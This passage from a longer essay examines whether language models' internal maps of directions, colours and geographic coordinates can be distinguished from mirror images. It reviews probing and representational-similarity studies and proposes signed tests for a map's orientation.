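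This explains why some outputs are wrong. If a model writes that São Paulo lies west of Lima, the sentence is false whatever the model's internal geometry, because English speakers have fixed what "west" means. The causal chain provides the shared object that Gardner's rules forbade.

The chain's implications for the internal map are less clear. The training text causes the model to develop an activation for "east", and that activation belongs to the word however the axes are turned. But the word's causal history does not show whether the model places eastern cities on the side that its later layers treat as east. Finding that out requires examining how the model uses the map. The causal and use-based accounts therefore complement each other more than they compete, since the first explains what the labels mean and the second explains how the map connects to them.

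Newman's argument may also apply here. He suggested that Russell needed direct knowledge of at least one relation, perhaps "causal proximity", the nearness of events to one another. *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) argues that Newman's objection extends to every version of the causal theory of perception. If people knew only the structure of causes, the original question would arise again for a causal chain and its mirror image. A defender of causal reference can answer that the chain only has to exist, since speakers referred to east long before they had a theory of how they did it. But this reply concerns what makes a map face one way, and a researcher who wants to know which way it faces still needs evidence about the chain.

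### Language models aligned with vision models

These distinctions help in judging a strong claim about similarity scores. *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2023) compares fourteen language models with fourteen vision models and argues that if the two kinds of representation have similar structures, a simple linear mapping would be enough "to make proxy inferences about the world and to establish reference".

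Li and colleagues were responding to a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which a system learns from English text and a large collection of photographs, but nothing connects the two. Bender and Koller argue that such a system could not answer a question like "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?" Li and colleagues reply that Bender and Koller assume the system's representations of text and of images are unrelated, and they set out to test that assumption.

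For each concept, researchers in one study separately averaged a vision model's responses to many images and a language model's responses to the corresponding word in sentences from Wikipedia. They used 70% of the concepts to fit a Procrustes alignment from the image vectors to the word vectors, with reflections allowed. For each remaining concept, they mapped its image vector into the language space and checked whether the right word was among the nearest of 79,059 candidates.

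The best pair of models, ResNet152 and OPT-30B, placed 64.1% of the held-out concepts within 100 words of a correct name. About a third came within ten words, and about one in twenty landed on exactly the right word. The baselines were far lower:

| Method | Correct word among the nearest 100 |
|---|---|
| ResNet152 mapped to OPT-30B | 64.1% |
| Words described only by length and frequency | 0.61% |
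| Random retrieval | 0.15% |
| Language model mapped to a shuffled copy of itself | 0.11% |

A mapping fitted only on nouns also carried over to other kinds of words. In a smaller test with 1,690 candidates, it placed 57.3% of adjectives and 61.2% of verbs within 100 words of the correct one, compared with a baseline below 8%. Results improved with the size of the language model and showed no sign of levelling off. All the models tested are much smaller than current ones.

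The shared structure is evidently real. If fitting an orthogonal matrix to labelled pairs were enough to produce these results, the shuffled copy would have done well too. But the researchers specified which image went with which word, so the structure did not establish the correspondence by itself. Their results beat the baseline with as few as 297 pairs, which is little help, but more than Bender and Koller's system receives.

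Li and colleagues also tried several algorithms that look for a mapping without any pairs, but none worked. When they started the algorithms from a correct mapping with some noise added, the algorithms could recover it up to a point, so Li and colleagues suggest that enough random restarts might succeed. The algorithms may have failed more because the search is hard than because the data are symmetric, since thousands of assorted nouns are unlikely to form a pattern with an exact mirror symmetry. For now, though, the labelled pairs help establish reference. They provide a causal link to the world, because a person looked at each set of photographs and recorded what it showed.

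The retrieval test is stricter than a similarity score because the mapping must work for concepts that were not used to fit it. Reflecting only the held-out words would make retrieval worse. But if the whole language space were reflected, refitting the alignment would absorb the reflection. Every image vector would keep the same nearest words, and the 64.1% figure would not change. Retrieval therefore shows that the held-out concepts have the same orientation relative to the vision model as the training concepts, whatever that orientation is.

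The study also provides little evidence about direction words. Its best-known figure counts an answer as correct if the intended word is among the nearest hundred, a neighbourhood that Li and colleagues describe as a coarse class of meanings. A model that exchanged "left" and "right" would probably still pass, because each word is likely to be in the other's neighbourhood. The vision models may not separate the two either, since Farzmahdi and colleagues found that the later layers of some image classifiers largely merge mirror images. A mapping with these limits may be enough for "palm tree" or "drinking fountain" to refer. To show that a language model's "left" refers to the left, a study would need images in which the side matters and a test that counts the opposite side as an error.

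### When everything is mirrored together

Such a test would compare the model's answers with a scene that the researcher can see. Huggett considers what a person with a perfectly symmetric body and brain could tell from the inside alone. An experimenter shines a light on one of the person's hands and asks whether it is the left. If the laws governing the brain don't distinguish left from right, lighting the other hand produces the exact mirror image of the first brain process. If thoughts depend only on the relations between the parts of the brain, the person has the same thought both times and is wrong once.

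An asymmetric brain solves the problem. Huggett imagines a person with an L-shaped region on one side of the brain and an R-shaped region on the other. The two hands then stand in different relations to the brain, so a light on one can cause a different thought from a light on the other. But a complete mirror image of this person, with the two regions also reversed, would think "it's left" when the light fell on the right hand, and the thought would feel the same. Huggett adds that people could detect such a duplicate by asking it to identify its left hand.

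A network can be put in the same position without changing its weights. Suppose we place a mirror in front of its camera and swap "left" and "right" in everything it reads and writes. A ball on the left now produces the activations that a ball on the right used to produce, so the network answers "right", which the swap turns back into "left". Every answer that was correct before is still correct, if the network handles mirrored scenes as well as ordinary ones. The inverted spectrum, a puzzle about people who use colour words alike but see different colours, has a similar form.

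The exchange must apply to every image, sentence and measurement. If it affected only the camera, the network could detect it from backwards lettering on shop signs, or from a film of Wu's experiment that showed the opposite result to the one in textbooks. If everything were mirrored in the same way, these discrepancies would disappear. Someone standing beside the camera could still discover the mirroring by holding up a ball and checking which activations it produced, but someone with only the network's weights and activations could not, because the weights would be unchanged and each activation would be one the network could have produced without the mirror.

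## Colour spaces matched with and without labels

In the late seventeenth century, John Locke imagined that a violet might look to one person the way a marigold looks to another. Both people would have learned to call the flower a violet, so naming it would never reveal the difference. Philosophers call this the inverted spectrum, and they most often discuss a version that swaps red and green. Hues form a circle, with red opposite green and yellow opposite blue. Reflecting the circle across the line from yellow to blue swaps every red with a green.

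People can also say which colours look alike, so the inversion would stay hidden only if it preserved every similarity between colours, as swapping east and west preserves the distances between the four compass points. If colour space is asymmetric, the inverted person's similarity judgements would reveal the inversion. The same asymmetry would let a researcher match two colour spaces without knowing which colour is which.

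### How symmetric is colour space?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia*, Bernard Harrison first raised asymmetry as a problem for the inverted spectrum in 1967. C. L. Hardin and others later developed the objection. *Explaining Colour Phenomenology* rules out the possible reflections of the colour circle one at a time.

Suppose the four pure hues stand at the compass points in the order red, yellow, green, blue. As with the compass directions, eight relabellings preserve the distances. But red and yellow look warm, while green and blue look cool, and an undetectable inversion would have to keep warm hues warm. Besides the relabelling that changes nothing, only the one that swaps red with yellow and green with blue does this. *Explaining Colour Phenomenology* uses a further asymmetry to rule out this swap too, and concludes that undetectable inversions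 of hue seem impossible.

Differences in lightness are another source of asymmetry. CIELAB, a standard colour space, gives each colour a lightness from 0 to 100, a position between green and red, and a position between blue and yellow. The distance between two colours roughly tracks how different they look. On a standard computer screen, pure yellow has a lightness of 97 and pure blue has a lightness of 32. Pure red is 176 units from blue and 114 from yellow, while pure green is 259 from blue and 66 from yellow. Exchanging red and green would therefore change four of the six distances among these colours. Part of this asymmetry comes from the choice of colours, because a screen's green is much lighter than its red and leans towards yellow.

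The vision scientist Stephen Palmer argued in 1999 that three transformations might still go undetected. One reverses the red–green axis, another reverses both blue–yellow and black–white, and the third reverses all three axes. The second would be harder to detect than exchanging blue and yellow alone, because pure yellow resembles white and pure blue resembles black. The second is also a half turn, with determinant +1, so an undetectable exchange of colours need not be a mirror image. Whether any of the three would go undetected depends on which colour categories matter. English, for example, has a basic word for light red, pink, but none for light green.

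Ross (1999), in *An externalist approach to understanding color experience*, objects that Palmer assumes phenomenal internalism, the view that the character of an experience depends only on what happens inside the person. If that character also depends on the objects people see, symmetries in colour space no longer limit what others can know about the experience. Van Gulick (1999), in *Out of sight but not out of mind*, also argues that colour experience depends on relations both inside and outside the colour space.

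Asymmetries have not ended the philosophical debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "detectable" means only detectable in principle, and that the difference in behaviour might be extremely subtle. *On the Coherence of Inversion* argues that the supposed proof against undetectable inversion proves too much. Levine replied to Hardin that asymmetries leave the explanatory gap open, and *Explaining Colour Phenomenology* asks whether they explain why green looks green rather than red.

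### Colour words compared with CIELAB

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues asked whether models trained only on text had learned how colours are arranged. They used a dataset in which 51 English speakers had named each of 330 colour chips. For each of the 18 most common colour words, they averaged the CIELAB coordinates of the chips given that name. They then recorded the responses of three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, to the words alone and in sentences such as "the skirt is red".

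For RSA, Abdou and colleagues compared the 153 similarities between pairs of words with those between the matching colours. They used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that usually gives lower values than Spearman's. RoBERTa's best layer reached 0.33 for words without context. BERT and ELECTRA reached 0.26 and 0.25 for words in sentences taken from the web. When they randomly shuffled the colours, the correlations were no longer significant.

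They also fitted a linear mapping that predicted each chip's CIELAB coordinates from the model's responses to its names. To check that the mapping had not just memorized the chips, they shuffled the coordinates and subtracted the variance it explained then from the variance it explained with the real ones. The difference reached 0.78 for ELECTRA and 0.76 for BERT. Flipping an axis would leave these scores essentially unchanged, as it would other regression scores.

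Abdou and colleagues concluded that text alone can teach a model an approximation of colour space, and that large-scale pretraining captures it "markedly better" than simpler methods. The evidence supports the first conclusion better than the second. FastText, an older method that learns one fixed vector per word, scored 0.23 under RSA, almost the same as BERT's 0.24 in standardized sentences. With the linear mapping, fastText scored 0.72.

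None of the RSA scores is high enough to rule out an exchange of red and green. If red and green are exchanged in an exact copy of the CIELAB distances between the four screen colours, the copy still correlates with the original, with a τ of 0.47 and a Spearman correlation of 0.71. This comparison is rough because the study used eighteen colours, but it shows that a positive correlation can survive the swap. Shuffling the colours at random does not test for the swap either, because a random shuffle almost never produces an orderly exchange.

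In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) examined six newer models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters, including one trained on images as well as text. They used 8,521 everyday colour descriptions in ten languages and 21,364 that were more inventive, such as "garden's darkest night", in six languages. They used a nonlinear version of CKA to compare the models' responses with CIELAB and the responses to different languages with one another. The ranges in the table run from the lowest-scoring model to the highest. The comparisons with CIELAB cover the five text-only models.

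| Comparison | Highest-scoring layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday English descriptions with CIELAB, samples of 122 | 0.20–0.26 | 0.08–0.17 |
| Descriptions with a basic colour word, with CIELAB | 0.31–0.41 | 0.06–0.16 |
| Descriptions without one, with CIELAB | 0.07–0.10 | 0.03–0.06 |
| One language with another | 0.56–0.71 (input layer) | 0.29–0.56 |

Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models share a geometry of colour language across languages, but that this geometry only weakly reflects perception. Their results narrow the 2021 claim by Abdou and colleagues without overturning it. Abdou and colleagues studied common colour words, and Loyola and colleagues also found the best alignment for descriptions containing such words. They found that the alignment largely disappears when people describe colours less directly, and that it fades towards the models' output. The two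 studies' scores are not directly comparable because they used different measures, models and descriptions.

The gap between the last row of the table and the others may be partly an artefact. The chance level of CKA rises with width, and a comparison between languages involves two wide layers of the same network, whereas CIELAB has only three coordinates. The languages may also share word fragments. Even real agreement between languages would not show that the colours are the right way round, because a model that swapped red and green in every language would get the same cross-language scores.

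Loyola and colleagues also report that layers closer to CIELAB do better on simple colour tasks, citing a correlation of 0.70 for one model and task. But only 15 of their 120 correlations (12.5%) were statistically significant, and about six would be expected by chance if the tests were independent.

### Matching without being told which colour is which

The scores so far all come from paired comparisons. An unpaired comparison uses two dissimilarity matrices, D and D′, to find which items correspond. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023) did this for people and language models, using Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*.

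The method looks for a table Γ in which the entry Γ(i, k) is the share of item i in the first space that goes to item k in the second. Each of the n items has the same total weight, 1/n. The best table minimizes

Σ (D(i, j) − D′(k, l))² Γ(i, k) Γ(j, l),

where the sum runs over all i, j, k and l. Matching i with k and j with l adds little to the sum if i and j are about as far apart in the first space as k and l are in the second. The formula never compares an item in one space directly with an item in the other. The minimum is the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, and it is zero if some one-to-one match preserves every distance.

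In a symmetric domain, the best match has equally good rivals. Write s(i) for the mirror partner of item i, and suppose that D(s(i), s(j)) = D(i, j) for every pair. If each item takes over its partner's match, the sum becomes

Σ (D(i, j) − D′(k, l))² Γ(s(i), k) Γ(s(j), l) = Σ (D(s(i), s(j)) − D′(k, l))² Γ(i, k) Γ(j, l).

This step only renames i and j. By the symmetry, the right-hand side equals the original sum, so the method gives no basis for choosing one match over the other.

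A structure has only one perfect match with a copy of itself if no relabelling except the trivial one preserves all the distances. The table shows the sum for several ways of matching four colours with an identical copy. In the symmetric circle, the four hues are at the compass points, and for the screen colours the distances are from CIELAB. Each set of distances is divided by its largest value, so that it runs from 0 to 1.

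| Match | Symmetric circle | Screen colours |
|---|---|---|
| Every colour with itself | 0 | 0 |
| Red and green exchanged | 0 | 0.034 |
| Blue and yellow exchanged | 0 | 0.153 |
| Red exchanged with yellow, green with blue | 0 | 0.061 |
| Only yellow and green exchanged | 0.043 | 0.014 |

The symmetric circle has eight perfect matches, but the screen colours have only one. Of the 23 wrong one-to-one matches for the screen colours, the best swaps yellow and green, which lie close together. This swap is not a reflection of the hue circle, so with noisy data, confusing two neighbouring colours could be a more likely error than reversing the circle.

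The matching rate, meaning the proportion of items matched correctly, can be low even when the structures agree perfectly. For 93 hues spaced evenly around a circle, 186 matches preserve every distance. Picking one of these at random would match one hue correctly on average, the same as a random shuffle. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance is therefore worth reporting alongside the matching rate. If both are low, the two structures agree under some relabelling, which might be a reflection. A high distance means that the structures differ, provided the search has found the best match.

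The best match is hard to find because a search can get stuck near a poor one. On the symmetric circle, sending half of red to red and half to green, and likewise for green, raises the sum from 0 to 0.125, so the perfect matches are separate minima with higher values between them. Kawakita and colleagues ran 500 searches from random starting points. They added a term that favours spread-out matches, varied its strength, and kept the result with the lowest distance.

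### GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and 93 colours

The human data came from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red–green colour blindness, who used an eight-point scale to rate how different two colours looked. Kawakita and colleagues asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to rate pairs of the same 93 colours, identified by HEX codes, six characters that specify the amounts of red, green and blue on a screen. They averaged five ratings for each pair. As baselines, they used distances in CIELAB and in RGB, the space of those three amounts.

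| Compared with people who have typical colour vision | Spearman correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 of 93 (91.4%) |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4 (4.3%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 (11.8%) |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5 (5.4%) |
| People with red–green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7 (7.5%) |

Random matching would get one colour right, or 1.1%. CIELAB correlates with the human judgements better than GPT-3.5 does and almost as well as GPT-4, yet it matches only four colours, fewer than GPT-3.5. A correlation can be high because both spaces put greens far from reds, even if the order of the greens differs. Matching individual colours requires the finer distances to agree as well.

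The matching rate is not enough to tell whether CIELAB's failed match was a mirror image. A reversed hue circle would still match any greys and the hues on the axis of reflection correctly, so a few correct colours are consistent with either a reflection or a disorderly match. Kawakita and colleagues do not say in their main text whether any of the failed matches was a reflection. GPT-3.5's errors mostly don't look like one, because many of its colours were matched to the correct colour or one near it. For CIELAB, similar colours did not end up together, which could happen with either a reflection or a disorderly match.

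Two checks would help to separate them. First, a researcher can calculate the sum for the correct match and compare it with the sum for the best match found. If the correct match has the lower sum, the search failed; if it has the higher sum, the wrong match fits the distances better. Second, the researcher can follow the colours around the hue circle, where a reflection keeps neighbours together but reverses their direction.

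We cannot tell a structure from its mirror image using only the plots of the matched colours. Kawakita and colleagues reconstructed the coordinates from distances and aligned them with the Procrustes method. They call the result an "orthogonal rotation matrix", but their procedure also allows reflections.

GPT-4's similarity matrix contains only the numbers it returned when given colour codes, so the result describes its behaviour, not its activations. The low matching rates for RGB and CIELAB suggest that GPT-4 did not simply calculate distances in either space, although it could have used a more complicated rule. GPT-4 Vision, which saw patches of colour instead of codes, gave similar results with a slightly lower matching rate. Kawakita and colleagues (2024), who had no access to GPT-4's embeddings, write in the published version of the study that it remains unclear whether its internal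 representations of colour resemble those of people.

### Matching people with people

The same group also compared people with one another. In *Is my "red" your "red"?* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025), they drew pairs of separate groups, each with 128 people, and repeated the draw 20 times. They counted how often a colour's correct partner was the best match, and how often it was among the best five:

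| Groups compared | Best match | Among the best five |
|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 5.4% |

Each group of 128 people supplied 9,600 ratings, or about two for each pair of colours. The comparison with GPT-4 averaged all 426 people with typical colour vision, which gives about 16 people for each pair. This averaging reduces noise and makes individual colours easier to match, so GPT-4's 91.4% does not mean that it resembles people more closely than they resemble one another.

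The failure to match the typical and colour-blind groups seems to reflect a real difference in structure. For colour-blind people, greenish and reddish colours lie close together. If their judgements had been a relabelled copy of the typical ones, the Gromov–Wasserstein distance between the groups would have been about as low as it was within each group. Kawakita and colleagues found that it was consistently higher. In their simulations, pairs of structures with correlations of about 0.7 matched anywhere from almost perfectly to at chance level, so the correlation of 0.66 in the example they show would not have predicted the failure.

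These results concern group averages. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that matching two individuals would take more than 4,000 judgements from each. Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) describes related work with children, whose experiences are hard to study because their language is limited. It suggests that people's colour experiences may be more universal than researchers had thought.

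A successful unpaired match shows that the measured similarities are lopsided enough to determine which colour corresponds to which. It is also good evidence that the two groups' judgements don't simply swap red and green. If one group had judged red as the other judged green, and vice versa, the method would have matched one group's red with the other's green.

Kawakita and colleagues treat matching structures as necessary but not sufficient for having the same experiences. IAI's *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* quotes *New Scientist* as calling the human study "the strongest evidence yet" that people share the same experiences of colour, and rejects that conclusion. If people judge colours by how they look, a match in a lopsided space counts against the version of Locke's story in which two people have the same set of colour experiences but attach them to different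 objects. The match cannot rule out that the two people have different sets of experiences with the same pattern of similarities. Palmer called this limit on behavioural evidence the isomorphism constraint. Similarity ratings may also partly reflect what people have learned about colour words.

Kawakita and colleagues state that they do not infer from GPT-4's match with human colour judgements that it is conscious or experiences colour as people do. The match also does not establish what GPT-4's internal states represent, because a spreadsheet containing its ratings would match the human judgements just as well, with 85 of 93 colours correct.

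## Decoding labelled coordinates: what the score hides and the fitted probe shows

Most of the colour comparisons used distances, which have no sign, but longitude is positive east of Greenwich and negative west of it. A linear probe can still accurately predict the longitudes of thousands of places from a model's activations when the model's map is mirrored. Fitting the probe corrects for the mirroring before anyone computes the score, so a good score does not show that the map has east and west the right way round.

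### Why the score stays the same

Let X be the centred activation matrix for a list of places, and let Y now hold their latitudes and longitudes, also centred. A linear probe is a matrix W with one column of weights for each coordinate, and its predictions are XW. Researchers usually fit it by ridge regression, which minimizes

‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖².

The first term measures the prediction error. The second penalizes large weights, so that a probe with thousands of weights does not simply memorize the training places. The researcher chooses the number λ by cross-validation, which tests the probe on training places left out of the fit. The solution is

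W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY.

If an orthogonal matrix Q reflects the activations, the best weights become

(QᵀXᵀXQ + λI)⁻¹QᵀXᵀY = Qᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹QQᵀXᵀY = QᵀW.

For any training or test place with activations x, the new prediction is xQQᵀW = xW, the same as before. R², the share of the variance in the true coordinates that the predictions explain, therefore stays the same.

In the toy town, with λ = 1 and the activations left uncentred for simplicity, the first unit's weight for predicting how far east a building lies is 5/6 before the axis flip and −5/6 after it. In both cases, the predictions for the station, hospital and church are −0.83, 1.67 and 0 kilometres, and R² is 0.97.

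Errors in the labels are just as hard to detect. If a researcher entered every longitude with the wrong sign, the labels would describe a mirror-image atlas. The probe's longitude weights and predictions would change sign, but R² would be the same as with the correct labels.

A nonlinear probe has the same limitation if it begins by multiplying the activations by adjustable weights, because those weights can undo the reflection. Choosing a target that depends on direction does not help either. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) evaluates predictions of azimuth, the compass bearing from one place to another, for unseen pairs of places. A mirrored map gives wrong bearings, but a probe trained on correct bearings would learn to correct for the reflection.

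Decoding scores and similarity scores are closely related. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey and Lipshutz, 2024) shows that CKA and CCA measure how well the best linear readouts of two systems agree, averaged over many decoding tasks. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) groups RSA, CKA and Procrustes with decoding accuracy for a similar reason. All of these scores depend on what can be read from the whole population of units, which a reflection does not change.

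The reflection changes the weights from W to QᵀW. If the researcher keeps the old weights and applies them to the flipped toy town, the predictions become 0.83, −1.67 and 0, and R² falls from 0.97 to −2.6. A negative R² means the predictions are worse than predicting the average coordinate for every place.

The sign of a single weight means little, because the sign of the unit it multiplies is arbitrary. Comparing two sets of weights for the same units is more informative. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), which probes for the positions of objects described in text, reasons that "above" and "below" might have opposite probe vectors. Opposite vectors would show that the model separates the two along one axis, but a model that had swapped them would also have opposite vectors. To test orientation by decoding, a researcher has to fit the weights on one set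 of stimuli and apply them, unchanged, to another.

### Maps decoded from Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) produced the best-known maps of this kind in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They asked whether language models learn only a large collection of correlations or something closer to a model of the world. They assembled three lists of place names and three of dated items (historical figures, artworks and newspaper headlines). The list of places around the world included cities, natural features and buildings, but left out those whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 5,000 views over three years.

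Gurnee and Tegmark ran each name through Meta's Llama-2 models, which have 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters. They recorded every layer's activations at the name's last token (a word or piece of a word) and fitted a ridge probe for each layer. The table gives R² on test items for a layer 60% of the way through each model:

| | World | United States | New York City | Historical figures | Artworks | Headlines |
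|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 39,585 | 29,997 | 19,838 | 37,539 | 31,321 | 28,389 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 | 0.785 | 0.788 | 0.564 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0.645 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 | 0.835 | 0.885 | 0.746 |

Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers, then levelled off. Nonlinear probes did little better on any list, which Gurnee and Tegmark took as strong evidence that the model encodes the coordinates linearly. Asking the model for a place's latitude and longitude before giving its name made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the score.

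A probe can find information that the model never uses, so they also looked for individual neurons whose input or output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe's. Some of these neurons tracked the locations of several kinds of place. In Llama-2-7B, they set such neurons to zero one at a time and looked for the Wikipedia passages where the model's next-token predictions worsened most. For one neuron, most passages described climates, many of them tropical. For another, several were sentences that should have ended in "Europe", including one about Mount Etna. They also took a neuron that tracked dates and held it at a range of values while the model completed a sentence giving the year of a song, film or book, which changed the predicted decade.

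These experiments suggest that the model uses the neurons. But Gurnee and Tegmark listed only the ten worst-affected passages for each neuron, which gives little idea of how much the neuron matters overall. Setting a neuron to zero also cannot reveal a map's orientation, because it removes the coordinate whichever end stands for east. Raising the neuron's activation and then lowering it could reveal the orientation.

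### Countries left out of the training data

Gurnee and Tegmark raised a serious objection to their own result. The model might have no map, only a separate on–off feature for each country. The probe could then give each feature the latitude and longitude of that country's centre as its weights, which would place every city at the centre of the right country. The map would look convincing, but all its geography would come from the labels used to fit the probe. In such a code, every country is equally far from every other, so exchanging any two would leave all the distances unchanged, and the activations have no handedness.

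Such a probe could score very well. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, calculated how well one could predict the same places' coordinates from only each place's country and the average position of that country's training places. The R² was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, both higher than Llama-2-70B's 0.911.

To test the objection, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted the probe without places from one country, applied it to that country's places, and repeated this for each country. If the model had only separate country features, the missing country's feature would never be active in the probe's training data. Ridge regression would give that feature a weight of zero, and the probe would put all the country's places at the average position of the training places.

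Proximity error is the fraction of places whose predicted positions lie closer to the target's true position than the target's own prediction does. Zero is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With Llama-2-70B, leaving a country out of the probe's training data raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. Leaving out an American state raised it from 0.121 to 0.188, and leaving out a New York borough raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, which is close to chance.

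In the plotted predictions, held-out countries were in the right relative positions but the wrong absolute ones. Gurnee and Tegmark judged relative position by the angle between a country's true and predicted centres. They concluded that the probes were reading features the model had learned, but "memorizing the transformation from model coordinates to human coordinates". That transformation is the matrix W, and it includes any reflection needed to turn the model's map into a human one.

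The held-out countries provide some evidence about orientation, because the probe's weights were fitted on other countries. If a country were on the wrong side of the model's map relative to the rest, its predicted centre should have been on the wrong side too. But the predicted centre would not reveal whether the country's interior was mirrored. Gurnee and Tegmark call the result weak evidence and point out that a hierarchy of features could explain it. If the model also had features for regions or continents, for example, the probe would place a held-out country near its neighbours even if the model had no map.

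In another test, they held out a whole type of place, such as natural features, instead of a country. With Llama-2-70B, the average error on the world list rose only from 0.113 to 0.147. If the model had represented natural features on a mirrored copy of its map of cities, the error should have been much larger. But country features could also explain this result, since mountains and cities belong to the same countries.

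### What names and word associations predict

Place names contain clues to location even without a language model. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) predicted the same coordinates from counts of the two- to four-letter sequences in each name. This gave an R² of 0.61 for the world, 0.46 for the United States and 0.33 for New York (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.37). For New York, Llama-2-7B's score of 0.219 is below that interval and Llama-2-70B's 0.359 is within it. Neither score is evidence of a map of the city, because borough names and street numbers in the text could account for it. The evidence for a map of the world is stronger, since Llama-2-70B's score of 0.911 covers (0.911 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61), or 77%, of the distance between the letter-count score and a perfect one.

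Barenholtz used a stronger comparison, static word vectors (one fixed vector per word, as in fastText). For places around the world, averaging the vectors of the words in each name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, against 0.87 for Llama-2-7B in his replication. A single static vector for each place, trained on Wikipedia and its links, reached 0.79. This second comparison gives the static vectors an advantage, because each one is already matched to the specific place its name refers to.

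Most of Llama-2's advantage came from putting places in the right country. Within countries, its predictions correlated with the true positions at only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. Barenholtz then removed everything in the activations that a linear map could predict from the country and fitted a new probe to the remainder. The correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. This probe used one set of weights for every country, so the rise is some evidence that most countries have the same orientation in the activations. But the probe was trained on places from those countries, and with 4,096 weights per coordinate it may have learned a separate layout for some of them.

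Barenholtz also held out each of five continents in turn. The table gives the median errors in degrees for Llama-2-7B and for GloVe, one of the sets of static word vectors:

| Held-out continent | Llama-2-7B, latitude / longitude | GloVe, latitude / longitude |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 19.5 / 16.9 | 24.7 / 32.9 |
| Americas | 26.6 / 152.5 | 19.1 / 141.9 |
| Asia | 6.5 / 70.3 | 12.0 / 76.9 |
| Europe | 34.4 / 23.6 | 37.8 / 38.7 |
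| Oceania | 54.4 / 147.8 | 61.2 / 168.2 |
| None (random split) | 3 / 8 | 12 / 34 |

Over all five continents, Llama-2's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, compared with 0.89 for both with a random split. The probe seems able to place a country left out of its training data when the neighbours are included, but not when the whole continent is left out. Barenholtz concludes only that decoding accuracy has not shown that language models have a map, not that they lack one.

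One might also expect this failure if the map is curved. Karkada and colleagues argue that models encode position as a set of waves across the map, like the sine and cosine waves for the months. A linear probe adds these waves together to approximate a straight scale of longitude. The approximation can be good in the region covered by the training places and poor beyond it, even if the underlying map is correct.

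### Coordinates without a handedness

Karkada and colleagues' theory also explains how a probe could succeed when the training text contains no information about handedness. As with the months, they assume that how often two place names occur near each other depends only on the distance between the places. For evenly spaced items, they prove that a linear probe can then recover the coordinates from the word embeddings, with an error that shrinks as the probe uses more of the waves. They found the predicted slow variation across the map in how word embeddings and language models represent the 48 contiguous American states.

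If the United States were mirrored and every city kept its name, text that followed this rule would therefore produce the same embeddings. A probe fitted to the mirrored atlas would get the same R² as one fitted to the real atlas. Real text also contains phrases such as "west of Chicago", which distinguish the real map from its mirror image, but a high R² does not show that the model learned anything from them.

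Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small networks on questions about 5,075 real cities identified only by code numbers. The networks never saw the coordinates. Two of the seven tasks were to give the distance between two cities and to say whether two line segments cross. Both tasks have the same answers in a mirrored world, so neither can teach a network to tell the real world from its mirror image. Park could decode coordinates linearly from most of the networks trained on a single task. The same activations looked different from other directions, and Park warns that "linear probing only surfaces what we look for".

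Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic to a network that had learned all seven tasks. Distances to a few known cities would be enough to fix each new city's position, including which side it lies on. But when Park taught the new cities mainly through distances, the network could not use them in the other tasks. Teaching them through angles worked much better. A network can therefore represent known places well and still fail to position new ones correctly, which is a reason to test new places separately.

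### Three signed tests

A signed test needs weights fitted on one part of the map and applied to another. The three tests below are proposals, although Barenholtz's work with held-out continents comes close to the first. They test whether different parts of the map, or the map and the model's direction words, have the same orientation. They can't detect a reflection of the whole layer, because the fitted weights compensate for it.

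| Fit the weights on | Apply them to | Result if the orientation agrees | Result if it is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in Africa | Places in Europe | Predicted longitude rises with true longitude | Predicted longitude falls as true longitude rises |
| Place names | Phrases such as "the east coast of Australia" | The eastern phrase gets a higher longitude than the western one | The eastern phrase gets a lower longitude |
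| A few cities | Sets of three other cities | Nearly all run the right way round | Nearly all run the wrong way round |

**From one continent to another.** Let W be the probe weights fitted on Africa, and let X₂ be the activations for Europe. If the model's Europe were mirrored relative to its Africa by a reflection Q, the predictions would be X₂QW instead of X₂W, and predicted and true longitudes within Europe would be negatively correlated. If both continents were mirrored, the fitted weights would be QᵀW, and the reflection would cancel because X₂QQᵀW = X₂W.

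The correlation is a better measure here than R², because it ignores errors in overall position and scale. A perfect map of Europe shifted by 100 degrees has a very low R² but a correlation of 1. Barenholtz's median errors cannot distinguish a shift from a reversal either. With an error of about 150 degrees, a typical place in the Americas lands in the eastern hemisphere, where most of the training places were, but the error doesn't show whether the American places are in the right order there. The researcher should report latitude as well, since a half turn of the map reverses both coordinates.

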